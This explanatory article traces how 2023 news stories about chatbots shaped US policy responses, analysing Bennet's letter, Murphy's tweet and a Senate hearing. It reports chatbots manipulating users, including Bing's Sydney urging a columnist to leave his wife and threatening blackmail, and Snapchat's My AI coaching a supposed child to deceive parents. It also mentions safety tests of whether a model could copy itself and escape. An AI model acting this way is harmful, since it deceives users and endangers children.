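# How News Coverage of AI Capabilities Influences Legislators and Regulators

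## How news coverage can reach a legislator or regulator

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) can influence law and regulation mainly by affecting which problems officials attend to and how they understand them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, reporters have published many stories about surprising behaviour by AI systems, and officials have followed some of them with letters, hearings, bills and rulings. On 21 March 2023, for example, Michael Bennet, a Democratic US senator from Colorado, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to ask how they protected children who used chatbots. He cited stories from the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times*, *The Verge* and *Time* about what chatbots had written to reporters and other users (Office of Senator Bennet, 2023).

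Footnotes like these are unusually good evidence that coverage influenced an official. More often, an official acts some weeks after a story appears, and an observer has to guess whether the story had anything to do with it. Scholars of politics and communication have studied versions of this problem for more than fifty years, and their main ideas are useful background for any particular case.

### Agenda-setting and framing

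Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people, including officials, think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in a 1972 article. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space, time and prominence each issue received in the news those voters used: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the NBC and CBS evening broadcasts. According to *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009), the voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking by news coverage almost perfectly.

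Weiss also says McCombs and Shaw concluded that influence ran one way, from the news to the voters. A match of this kind can't establish that. Voters and editors might both have been responding to the same war and riots, or editors might have been covering what readers already cared about. McCombs and Shaw conceded in the article that their correlations were not proof, and ten years later opinion was still divided over the causal direction, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982).

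A second gap in applying the 1972 Chapel Hill study to legislators is that it was about voters. Everett Rogers and James Dearing, later scholars whom Weiss discusses, separated the media agenda and the public agenda from the policy agenda, the issues that governments act on. An issue can gain salience, or prominence in people's attention at a given time, among the public without moving up the policy agenda.

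Framing is how a story presents an issue once it has people's attention. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the certain programme. When the psychologists described the same programmes by deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), only 22% chose the certain one.

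Entman stressed that frames work by omission as much as by inclusion. For AI stories this is probably the more important half, because the details that most often drop out are the ones a regulator would need: what the testers typed, how many times they tried, and whether the episode was a test in the first place. Two ways of describing the same event show the difference:

- Snapchat's chatbot taught a 13-year-old girl to lie to her parents.
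- In a test, an adult who had registered with Snapchat's chatbot as a 13-year-old girl sent messages about a trip with a 31-year-old man, and the program produced suggestions for lying to her parents about it.

The opening sentence is an anthropomorphic description, which gives an AI system human traits such as wanting, deciding, lying or teaching itself. The longer sentence is a technical description, which covers what a system was given, what it produced, how often and under what test conditions. That description is still incomplete. Bennet's letter mentions the episode but gives no figure for how often such messages produced such replies. Because no child took part in the test, both sentences make a capability claim, which is a statement about what an AI system can do rather than what harm it has done.

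Anthropomorphic wording can be accurate. The program did produce the suggestions, and a real 13-year-old might have received them. But the short sentence presents the program as the culprit, while the long one directs attention to Snap, which decided what its software would send to accounts registered to teenagers. The long sentence is also too long for a headline.

### Policy windows and policy entrepreneurs

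Attention to a problem does not supply anything to do about it. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people inside the US government. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, sets out the model and applies it to AI. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run partly independently of one another:

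- In the problem stream, events, statistics and feedback from existing programmes turn conditions that people had put up with into problems that seem to demand action.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that look unworkable or unacceptable.
- In the politics stream, the public mood, the activity of interest groups and the composition of the government make officials more or less receptive.

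A policy window is a short period in which attention, a proposal and political will coincide, making action possible. Policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who use these windows, promote a ready-made proposal and wait for a moment when officials will take it up. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). He defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", a definition that Petridou, Sparf and colleagues repeat in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*. The term does not imply profit, and an elected politician can be a policy entrepreneur.

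If Kingdon is right, a news story gives someone an opportunity to propose a policy they already had, and seldom gives an official a new one. The proposal can still fail. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate success, which comes only when officials choose an idea over its competitors and formally adopt it.

Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020, before the chatbot stories began. The overwhelming majority of the events and indicators they discussed concerned economic benefits or competition with other countries. The documents also contained plenty of general statements about ethics, but these often led to no specific proposal. Strategy documents are a poor guide to what individual legislators were reading, but Schiff's sample suggests that in 2020 it was easier to find ready-made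 proposals for research funding and workforce training than for dealing with a chatbot that gives bad advice to a child.

### Indexing, or influence in the other direction

Officials also influence news coverage. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett used the term "indexing" for journalists' tendency to keep the range of views in the news in line with the range of views among officials. He tested this idea in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), using all 2,148 articles and editorials on Nicaragua that the *New York Times* listed in its index between January 1983 and mid-October 1986. President Reagan was then asking Congress to fund the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government.

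Of the 889 opinions about the policy that appeared in news articles, 604 came from US government institutions and 139 from Americans outside government. Opposition on the editorial and opinion pages also rose and fell with the opposition in Congress that the news pages reported, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure (1 would be a perfect match).

That might only mean that the paper and Congress were weighing the same arguments. To address this possibility, Bennett looked at 1986, when the House opposition collapsed after a White House campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Opposing voices from Congress fell from 19% of all opinions in the paper to 5%. The paper's editorial opposition fell to the bottom of its earlier range at the same time, although public opposition in the Harris poll stayed stable, averaging nearly 60%. The arguments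 had not changed much, but fewer officials were making them.

This evidence covers one newspaper's reporting on one foreign-policy dispute, and Bennett expected indexing to be most consistent in military matters, foreign affairs, trade and macroeconomic policy. If that carries over to AI, coverage of rivalry with China should follow officials' views more closely than coverage of children and chatbots does. Kingdon similarly judged that, in American politics generally, the media mostly report what is going on in government and examples of their independent influence are fairly rare (quoted in Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006, *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*).

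### Routes from a story to an official

News coverage can influence government by several routes. The simplest is that legislators and their staff read the story. Walgrave and Van Aelst describe politicians as heavy consumers of news who respond partly as other citizens do, by taking an issue's prominence as a sign of its importance. Politicians also use the news to follow and signal to one another. The effect should be stronger when an issue is new, so that politicians have not yet settled on a position, and when it is hard to observe without the media. Chatbots met both conditions in early 2023, at least for officials who had not used one.

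News coverage can also influence officials through their concern about constituents, even if no constituent calls or writes. According to Walgrave and Van Aelst, the most important reason politicians take up a story is that they see coverage as a sign of what the public cares about and expect voters to judge them on it. Politicians can respond this way even if the coverage has little effect on voters, as long as they believe it affects them. An official who ignores a widely covered problem risks looking incompetent or indifferent. Coverage should have more influence where polls are scarce, as they tend to be when a subject is new.

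Advocates also bring stories to officials, and sometimes produce them. The Snapchat test came from a Twitter post by Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, and Bennet's staff cited the post directly. An advocate who also brings a proposal is acting as a policy entrepreneur.

Finally, a company's own announcement can become the story, whether it is a product launch, a published test of its model or a warning about what the model can do. The company knows the system best but also has the most to gain from giving a particular impression of it, which is a reason to read its capability claims closely but not to dismiss them.

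Bennet's letter has traces of three of these routes. Of its 17 footnotes, eight cite newspapers, magazines or other news outlets, five cite companies' announcements, two cite Harris's post, and the other two cite a survey of teenagers and a government health report. None refers to a constituent, but that may be a poor guide to how many constituents had been in touch, since a phone call to a Senate office seldom leaves a public record. Documents will probably understate the influence of constituents for this reason.

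### What officials can do

Official responses differ a great deal in weight. From lightest to heaviest:

1. A public statement, such as an interview, a social media post or a speech. Any official can make one the same day at almost no cost.
2. A letter. The official puts questions on record and usually sets a deadline, but a letter from an individual legislator compels nobody to answer.
3. A hearing. A committee has to spend time and staff on it, and witnesses have to answer questions in public.
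4. A bill. Its sponsors commit themselves to specific text, though Congress enacts only a few of every hundred bills that its members introduce.
5. Binding action: a law, rule, order or enforcement case with legal force.

The order roughly follows Walgrave and Van Aelst's distinction between symbolic and substantial responses. They expect coverage to affect symbolic responses much more, because a politician can show concern quickly and with little effort, while changing policy takes votes, money and time. A bill can be hard to classify, since its sponsor may intend to pass it or may want to be seen introducing it.

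How an official can respond to a news story depends on the institution. A committee of the US Congress can call witnesses, subpoena documents, amend bills and send them to the full chamber, but it cannot make law. A bill must pass both chambers and be signed by the president, or win a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The majority party's chairs generally decide which hearings take place, so a minority member who wants to react to a story can often do little more than issue a statement, write a letter or introduce a bill.

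A federal agency can impose legal requirements on companies without a new vote in Congress, but only under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand information from a company and bring a case against it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, can rule that an existing law covers a new technology. Such a ruling can come quickly, but a new rule usually takes months or years because the agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments. A court may then strike the rule down. If no existing law fits the problem, the agency can do little more than warn about it.

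State legislatures can pass laws that bind companies doing business in the state, and state attorneys general can enforce them. Many legislatures meet for only part of the year, so if a story breaks just after a session ends, legislators may have to wait until the next session to act on it. Congress can override state law with federal law, a power known as preemption.

Walgrave and Van Aelst cite research finding that coverage was more likely to move an institution to act when the issue was clearly its responsibility, and that shared responsibility led to little action. In 2023, no US agency was responsible for AI as such. The research therefore suggests that news about AI would prompt many statements and letters, but binding action mostly when an existing law covered the subject of the story.

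### Telling influence from coincidence

Timing alone can't show whether a news story led to a bill. If a story appears in March and a senator introduces a bill in April, the story may have prompted the bill. But the senator's staff may have been drafting the bill since the previous autumn, and the reporter may have written the story because they knew it was coming. Walgrave and Van Aelst mention a 1977 study by the political scientist Jack Walker of three safety laws that passed the US Senate, in which the *New York Times* followed the legislative process rather than led it. One event may also have caused both the story and the bill. Rogers and Dearing give the example of a major earthquake, which reporters, the public and officials will all treat as important without taking cues from one another.

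Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, complains that researchers too often take the official reaction for granted and treat it as mechanical. Four questions help to avoid this:

1. Does an official document cite the story?
2. Did the proposal exist before the story?
3. What else was happening at the time?
4. Did the response last after the coverage faded?

A citation in a letter, transcript, bill or ruling is a documentary trace, meaning evidence that the document's author relied on a particular story. It shows that the story reached the office but not that it changed anyone's mind, because an aide can add footnotes to a letter that the senator had already decided to send. A missing citation proves even less, since officials have no duty to list what they read.

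The age of a proposal helps show whether a news story influenced its content or only its chance of advancing. If the text is older than the story, the story did not produce the idea, but it may have created an opportunity to advance it. This effect can still be large, because the proposal might otherwise have been ignored for years. If the text is new, the story may have shaped its content too, so the story's accuracy matters much more.

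A legislator or regulator may have been responding to something other than news coverage, such as a product launch, an election, a lawsuit, or a colleague's competing bill. What else was happening is usually the hardest question to answer well, because the list of possible explanations has no natural end.

The duration of a response mainly indicates how substantial it is. Walgrave and Van Aelst reason that fast responses are usually symbolic, since few officials can make sweeping decisions at short notice, and that slower ones are more likely to be substantial. A letter that nobody follows up after reporters move on was probably a response to the coverage, and perhaps to nothing else. A rule that takes effect two years later must have had other support along the way, so it is more consequential but harder to attribute to any one story.

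Even good answers to all four questions leave a selection bias. Walgrave and Van Aelst point out that politicians do not react to most coverage. The stories they ignore leave no response to study, so researchers who collect episodes in which officials did respond can learn how influence works when it happens, but cannot estimate how often it happens.

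## Chatbot stories of early 2023 and the first Senate hearing

Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023. On Valentine's Day, the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours exchanging messages with it. The program, which gave its name as Sydney, produced messages declaring love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) took back his earlier verdict that Bing was his new favourite search engine. He wrote that the program's "emergent abilities" frightened him, using the term loosely, as others soon would.

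The *Times* also published the whole exchange, about 10,000 words, so readers could check the column against it. The story was accurate in that the program did produce those sentences. But it was a single conversation, and not a typical one, since few people talk to a search engine for two hours. In an interview for The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), Roose said he started the conversation after seeing screenshots from people who were testing the chatbot's limits.

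McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, went back to the conversation log and compared it to improvised theatre, in which a performer accepts whatever a partner proposes and builds on it. If the comparison is fair, the columnist's half of the conversation matters as much as Microsoft's software, and short summaries of the story tend to leave that half out.

Two days after the column, Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public. Microsoft soon limited how long a Bing chat could last, without waiting for a letter from an official. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the complaint he heard most often about chatbots was that they were boring.

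The story that mattered more for children was a *Washington Post* column published on 14 March 2023. Its author, Geoffrey Fowler, tested My AI, a chatbot that Snap had offered to Snapchat's paying subscribers since late February. He posed as a 15-year-old and told the program that his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat. According to the text of the column in Evilletimes' *Today's Tech Thing* (2023), the program first encouraged an honest conversation with them, then explained how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. Fowler wrote that it veered between "responsible adult and pot-smoking older brother", sometimes in one conversation.

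The most disturbing exchanges came from a test by Aza Raskin, who co-founded the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris. Raskin signed up as a 13-year-old girl and told My AI about a romance with someone 18 years older. The reply began "That's great news!", according to Dazed's *Snapchat virtual friend My AI is a Black Mirror episode*. When he asked about a first sexual experience, the program recommended safe sex and suggested candles and music. Harris posted the results on Twitter on 10 March, and Fowler (2023), in *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI*, credited Raskin with the test.

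*My AI*, a later assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, found that reviewers could still easily get similar replies from accounts that simulated underage users. Neither Fowler nor Raskin measured how often a real teenager would get one.

### Senator Bennet's letter

Bennet wrote to the five companies a week after Fowler's column appeared. Sorting his 17 footnotes by the kind of evidence behind them gives a more mixed picture than the phrase "news reports" suggests:

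- **Footnotes 1 to 6** document launches and plans. Five cite announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Snap, and footnote 4 cites a Bloomberg report on Google's plans to put generative AI into its biggest products. None concerns misbehaviour.
- **Footnote 7** is Fowler's column, a reporter's own test.
- **Footnotes 8 and 9** are Harris's Twitter post. They support three examples: hiding a bruise before a visit from child protection officers, lying to parents about the trip with a 31-year-old man, and the candles.
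- **Footnote 10** is a survey by the Pew Research Center, the source for the claim that almost 60% of American teenagers use Snapchat.
- **Footnote 11** is a *Wired* essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. Bennet cited it for a case in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, produced text urging a research account to commit suicide.
- **Footnote 12** is Roose's column, a reporter's own conversation.
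- **Footnotes 13 and 14** are articles in *The Verge* and *Time* about other people's conversations with Bing, including verbal abuse of a user and a threat to blackmail a professor.
- **Footnotes 15 to 17** are background: a *Times* article on chatbots and disinformation, writing on adolescent development, and federal figures on teenage girls' mental health.

Only four of these nine alarming examples involved someone posing as a child, and three of those four came from the advocates' post. Bennet's text called the testers "researchers", which is defensible but hides that they were campaigning on the subject. Nextgov's *‘Alarming Content’ from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says* (2023) then misattributed the 13-year-old-girl test to the *Post* reporter.

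Bennet also left out the better parts of My AI's replies, which suggested an honest talk with parents and gave advice about safe sex. His examples are still true, and a program that gives a child good advice and then explains how to ignore it is unsafe. But a reader of the letter would think My AI was uniformly bad, when the tests showed that it was inconsistent. Bennet was more careful with Bing, writing only that the chatbot "claimed" to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams.

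The letter's questions improved on its sources because they were about company conduct and did not depend on whether a chatbot can love, lie to or threaten anyone. Bennet asked what safety features the companies had or planned for young users, whether they had assessed potential harms before release, how they audited their models and whether the public could see the audits. He also asked what they did with the data young users typed in and how many staff worked on safe deployment.

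The companies had until 28 April to answer. None of the five appears to have published a reply, though they may have answered privately. Two weeks after the letter, Snap announced changes in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*. It said My AI would take account of a user's registered birth date even if the user never mentioned an age, and it promised to show parents whether and how often their teenagers used the chatbot. The announcement does not mention Bennet, and Snap attributed many of its lessons to people who had tried to trick the program. Snap had reason enough to make these changes without Bennet's letter, because Fowler and Harris had already embarrassed it. Snap later let parents switch off the chatbot's replies, according to WSVN's *Snapchat to let parents decide whether their teens can use*.

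The same announcement gave the frequency figure missing from the stories. Snap judged 0.01% of My AI's responses, or one in 10,000, to be "non-conforming". This offers limited reassurance because Snap counted replies that referred to things like violence, drugs or sexually explicit terms, and the most common examples repeated users' own rude words. A message explaining how to hide an app from your parents contains nothing on that list. The figure also covers everyone's chats, including those about films and sport, so it doesn't show how often My AI responded badly in the small share of chats where a child asked about something dangerous.

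Bennet would probably have written to these companies about something in 2023 even without the chatbot stories. He had introduced a bill for a federal commission on digital platforms in 2022, before any of the stories appeared, and in an August 2025 press release his office placed the chatbot letter in a long run of work on children's online safety. But the stories supplied the letter's examples and most likely its timing. It is hard to see what a letter about chatbots and children would have contained without them.

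### "It decided to teach itself"

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, posted on Twitter on the night of 26–27 March 2023 that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had built this into the model or programmed it to learn chemistry, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then made the knowledge available to anyone who asked. He ended by warning that something was coming and that "We aren't ready."

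Three weeks later, on 16 April, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google's AI. Correspondent Scott Pelley said that one AI program had "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". The transcript is in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*. The broadcast cannot have been the source of the senator's very similar claim, which was made before it aired.

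Murphy almost certainly got the claim from a talk by Harris and Raskin, the advocates behind the Snapchat test. A person with knowledge of the matter told The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* that Murphy had drawn on their presentation. The wording supports this, since Harris and Raskin said in the talk that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that companies had shipped the ability to over 100 million people before anyone noticed it. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), which released a recording on 24 March, two days before Murphy's post, describes showing the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

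The claim passed from advocates to Senator Murphy without going through a reporter. Murphy made it less accurate by adding that the system had decided something, although Harris had said explicitly in the talk that he was not claiming the systems had minds or goals of their own.

#### Why the claims were wrong

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT starts as a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers choose an enormous collection of text, and training on it adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve those predictions. ChatGPT's training text included a great deal of writing about chemistry. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Melanie Mitchell (2023), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote that the chemistry was in the training data and that the system contained no agent that could decide to study it. She had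 already replied to Murphy on Twitter that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence was incorrect.

That was a little too strong. In a narrow sense, nobody programmed ChatGPT to do chemistry. No engineer wrote rules for reactions, and its developers did not know in advance everything the model would be able to do. Some of the rebuttals also described the technology poorly. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, which describes how it was built but badly understates what it could do. Murphy's worry that a widely available program might help people with dangerous chemistry was reasonable and did not depend on the program having decided anything.

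The Bengali claim is easier to check, because Google had published what went into the model. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, the model that then powered its chatbot Bard. BuzzFeed News reported that the paper gives Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026%. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, so the data included roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali, and the language was not new to the model.

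Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described the same ability much more carefully at the company's 2022 developer conference. He said Google had never trained PaLM on *parallel* sentences in Bengali and English, or explicitly taught it to translate or answer questions. After the broadcast, a Google spokesperson, Jason Post, repeated that distinction and said the company had never claimed PaLM was not trained in Bengali. Google had trained it to complete sentences in many languages, and it became able to translate between them as a result.

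This result is surprising and interesting, but it is different from learning a language with no exposure to it, which is what CBS reported and what Margaret Mitchell said was impossible. Google's executives could have prevented some of the confusion, since its vice president James Manyika told Pelley on camera that after a small amount of prompting the program could "translate all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. CBS gave BuzzFeed News no on-the-record response. The online transcript now has an editor's note saying that CBS edited the text to match the video, but the sentence about Bengali is still there.

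The same *60 Minutes* report also contained a good technical description. Manyika explained next-word prediction to Pelley using the phrase "peanut butter and jelly", and said of the humanlike replies, "There's nobody there." Viewers later heard that the systems were teaching themselves skills.

#### What "emergent" means

Pelley misleadingly introduced the Bengali example as a case of "emergent properties". Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it but smaller models built in the same way do not, so that it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. Harris and Raskin had explained this fairly well a month before the CBS broadcast. They described a model that kept failing at arithmetic as its developers made it bigger, until at some size it began to succeed. They also described a model that had seen many languages but had practised answering questions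 only in English, and that began to answer them in Persian once it was large enough. This second example is close to what happened with PaLM and Bengali, which CBS described incorrectly.

Emergence in this sense refers to what happens as a model grows. It does not mean that the relevant material was missing from the training data or that the model chose to learn something.

Even the suddenness of new abilities can be partly an effect of scoring. Suppose an arithmetic test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right. If errors on different digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power), while a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%. Steady progress on digits then looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. This raises the question of how much emergence remains after accounting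 for scoring, which matters to regulators because they want to know whether there will be warning before dangerous abilities appear.

#### What the claims led to

Murphy did not retract the post. He replied that he had been "using shorthand" and knew AI did not learn "like a human", and he accused the critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". The Daily Beast read one of his replies as partly admitting a mistake. "Taught itself" may well be shorthand, since engineers say similar things, but "It decided to" is harder to excuse that way.

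The accusation of bullying was unfair to the most important critics. Melanie Mitchell wrote that many of them, herself included, strongly favoured the transparency and accountability that Murphy wanted from technology companies. Bender objected that the Google segment's talk of mysterious emergent properties "makes it harder to create appropriate regulation", because it moves responsibility from the companies to the systems. Murphy's post has the same defect, because saying that ChatGPT decided to learn chemistry implies that nobody at OpenAI chose the chemistry texts.

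Both claims were embarrassing errors that misinformed a large audience, but no bill or hearing appears to have followed from either. Murphy did not sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee on technology held a hearing on AI seven weeks later, and nobody at that hearing mentioned self-taught chemistry, Bengali or *60 Minutes*. The closest anyone came was near the end, when the chair asked about systems with "self-awareness, self-learning". Marcus, a witness, answered that current systems showed some modest self-improvement, and that a lot more might come in two years or in twenty.

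### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Marcus. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat like Murphy, began by playing a recording that sounded like him giving his opening statement. Software trained on his floor speeches had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the program had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin.

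The demonstration had an advantage over a news story because everyone in the room could hear it work. The committee had also created its own news event, so the reporters covering it were following officials, as one would expect from Bennett's indexing theory.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, then said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". This is the best evidence in the transcript that public attention affected the hearing's timing. But Hawley named no news story, and most of the technology's sudden fame came from ChatGPT, which millions of people had used themselves.

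#### What the senators had been reading

In the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), only Marcus brought up the February and March stories. In his opening statement he described a system "made available to millions of children" that had coached a supposed 13-year-old in deceiving her parents, though he named neither Snapchat nor the tester. Raskin's test had now come before senators twice in eight weeks, in Bennet's letter and in Marcus's testimony, both times in its strongest form. Marcus also described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist, and an open-source model that seemed to have played a role in a suicide.

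Roose's column came up in the last half-hour, after Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the power of a few large companies. Marcus replied that he had "radically changed the shape" of his life because of Sydney, and that he had mostly stopped writing about technical questions in mid-February to work on policy. He was alarmed less by the chatbot's advice about divorce than by Microsoft's decision to keep the product on the market. He said Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model after problems, and that he would have temporarily withdrawn Bing's chatbot too.

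The column influenced the Senate indirectly, in a way that is hard to classify. It helped turn Marcus from an academic critic into an advocate, and he then became a Senate witness. It could not have been the whole cause, since Marcus had already published in December the warnings that Bennet cited.

No senator mentioned Bing, Roose or Fowler. They brought up other things:

- Hawley asked about an academic paper on predicting survey answers with language models, IBM's reported plan to cut 7,800 jobs, and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
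- Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread widely online.
- Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, quoted a podcast in which Altman had discussed legal liability.
- Several of them described their own experiments. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling place in a Bloomington church, and it had sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks.

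At least four senators, including Blumenthal, had tried the technology or had their staff try it. Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that coverage matters most when officials can't observe an issue for themselves. If so, chatbot stories would have lost influence as senators tried the technology. The transcript is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a senator might have opened ChatGPT in March as a result of reading Roose in February.

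The senators' memory of social media was by far the strongest influence on the discussion. Durbin, Blumenthal, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Chris Coons of Delaware all said in some form that Congress had acted too late on social media, and they kept returning to Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. A week earlier, the full committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children. On the morning of the hearing, another Senate committee held a hearing on the government's own use of AI. Given this activity, Congress would very probably have held some hearing on AI in 2023 even without Roose's chatbot story.

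#### The proposals

Graham made the bluntest case for a new agency. He said that nobody can just build a nuclear power station, and that Congress should give an agency the power to grant and revoke licences for AI tools. Altman agreed. When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what he would do if he were king for a day, Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. He told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, but that he would prefer one based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

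Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Montgomery disagreed with them both and argued for IBM's "precision regulation", in which existing regulators would apply strict rules to high-risk uses such as elections, and the technology itself would need no licence. When Booker questioned her, she accepted that a specialised agency might have a place.

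Blumenthal suggested scorecards, like the nutrition labels on food, based on independent tests of a model's accuracy. Altman and Hirono discussed a simpler labeling rule, under which anyone publishing an AI-generated image would have to say so, and Hirono remarked that this needed no licensing scheme. Hawley, who thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, proposed letting people who were harmed sue the companies in federal court.

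Very little of this was new. IBM had been calling for precision regulation for years, Bennet's commission bill dated from 2022, and Blumenthal said he had advocated abolishing Section 230 some 15 years earlier. Montgomery herself described the policy window, saying that a period of focused public attention was "precisely the time to define and build the right guardrails".

Congress did not create the licence or the agency. Bennet and Peter Welch of Vermont, who spoke at the hearing, reintroduced their commission bill that month, but it did not pass. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill in June to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, and in September they published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. Neither became law. The federal measure closest to Altman's computing threshold was a rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 that required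 developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Efforts to label AI-generated content made slightly more progress, though they produced only requests and voluntary commitments. In June 2023 Senator Michael Bennet wrote to technology companies again, this time asking them to identify such content (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Urges Digital Platforms and AI Developers to Label AI-Generated Content*, 2023). He wanted answers by 31 July on what technical standards they used and how they enforced their policies (Axios, *First look*, 2023). This letter concerned disinformation and elections rather than children or chatbots that professed love to users. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images.

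#### Who set the terms

Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that sold AI, and the senators treated them with unusual warmth. Durbin called it historic that large corporations had come to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Ossoff asked Altman to draft a definition of what a law should cover on the spot.

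A company that helps choose the problem, the remedy and the regulator may choose ones that suit it. At the hearing, Marcus called this risk regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mostly keep small competitors out. Bender had told The Daily Beast in March that companies selling these systems, "notably OpenAI", would rather have policymakers worry about sentient machines than about data and accountability. Altman's licensing proposal was open to a similar objection, because he told Hirono that it was meant for future systems and not for what models could already do. Montgomery, whose company did not sell chatbots to consumers, said that Congress should hold companies responsible for the harm they were already doing, with or without an agency. Whether talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms became a much larger argument later in 2023.

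Some of the transcript counts against the criticism. Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source projects. Graham, Durbin and Hawley all pressed him on whether people could sue OpenAI, a topic companies would rather avoid. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that a new agency would be useless without money and scientific expertise, because the companies would "run circles around" it. He also observed that industries tend to favour regulation in general but oppose specific rules.

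The industry clearly had a large part in choosing the remedies under discussion, but it is much less clear that it gained a regulation it wanted, since no federal regulation followed. That may have suited a company whose products were already on sale, but the hearing record can't show whether Altman preferred it.

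## The 2023 extinction statement and Britain's AI safety summit

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

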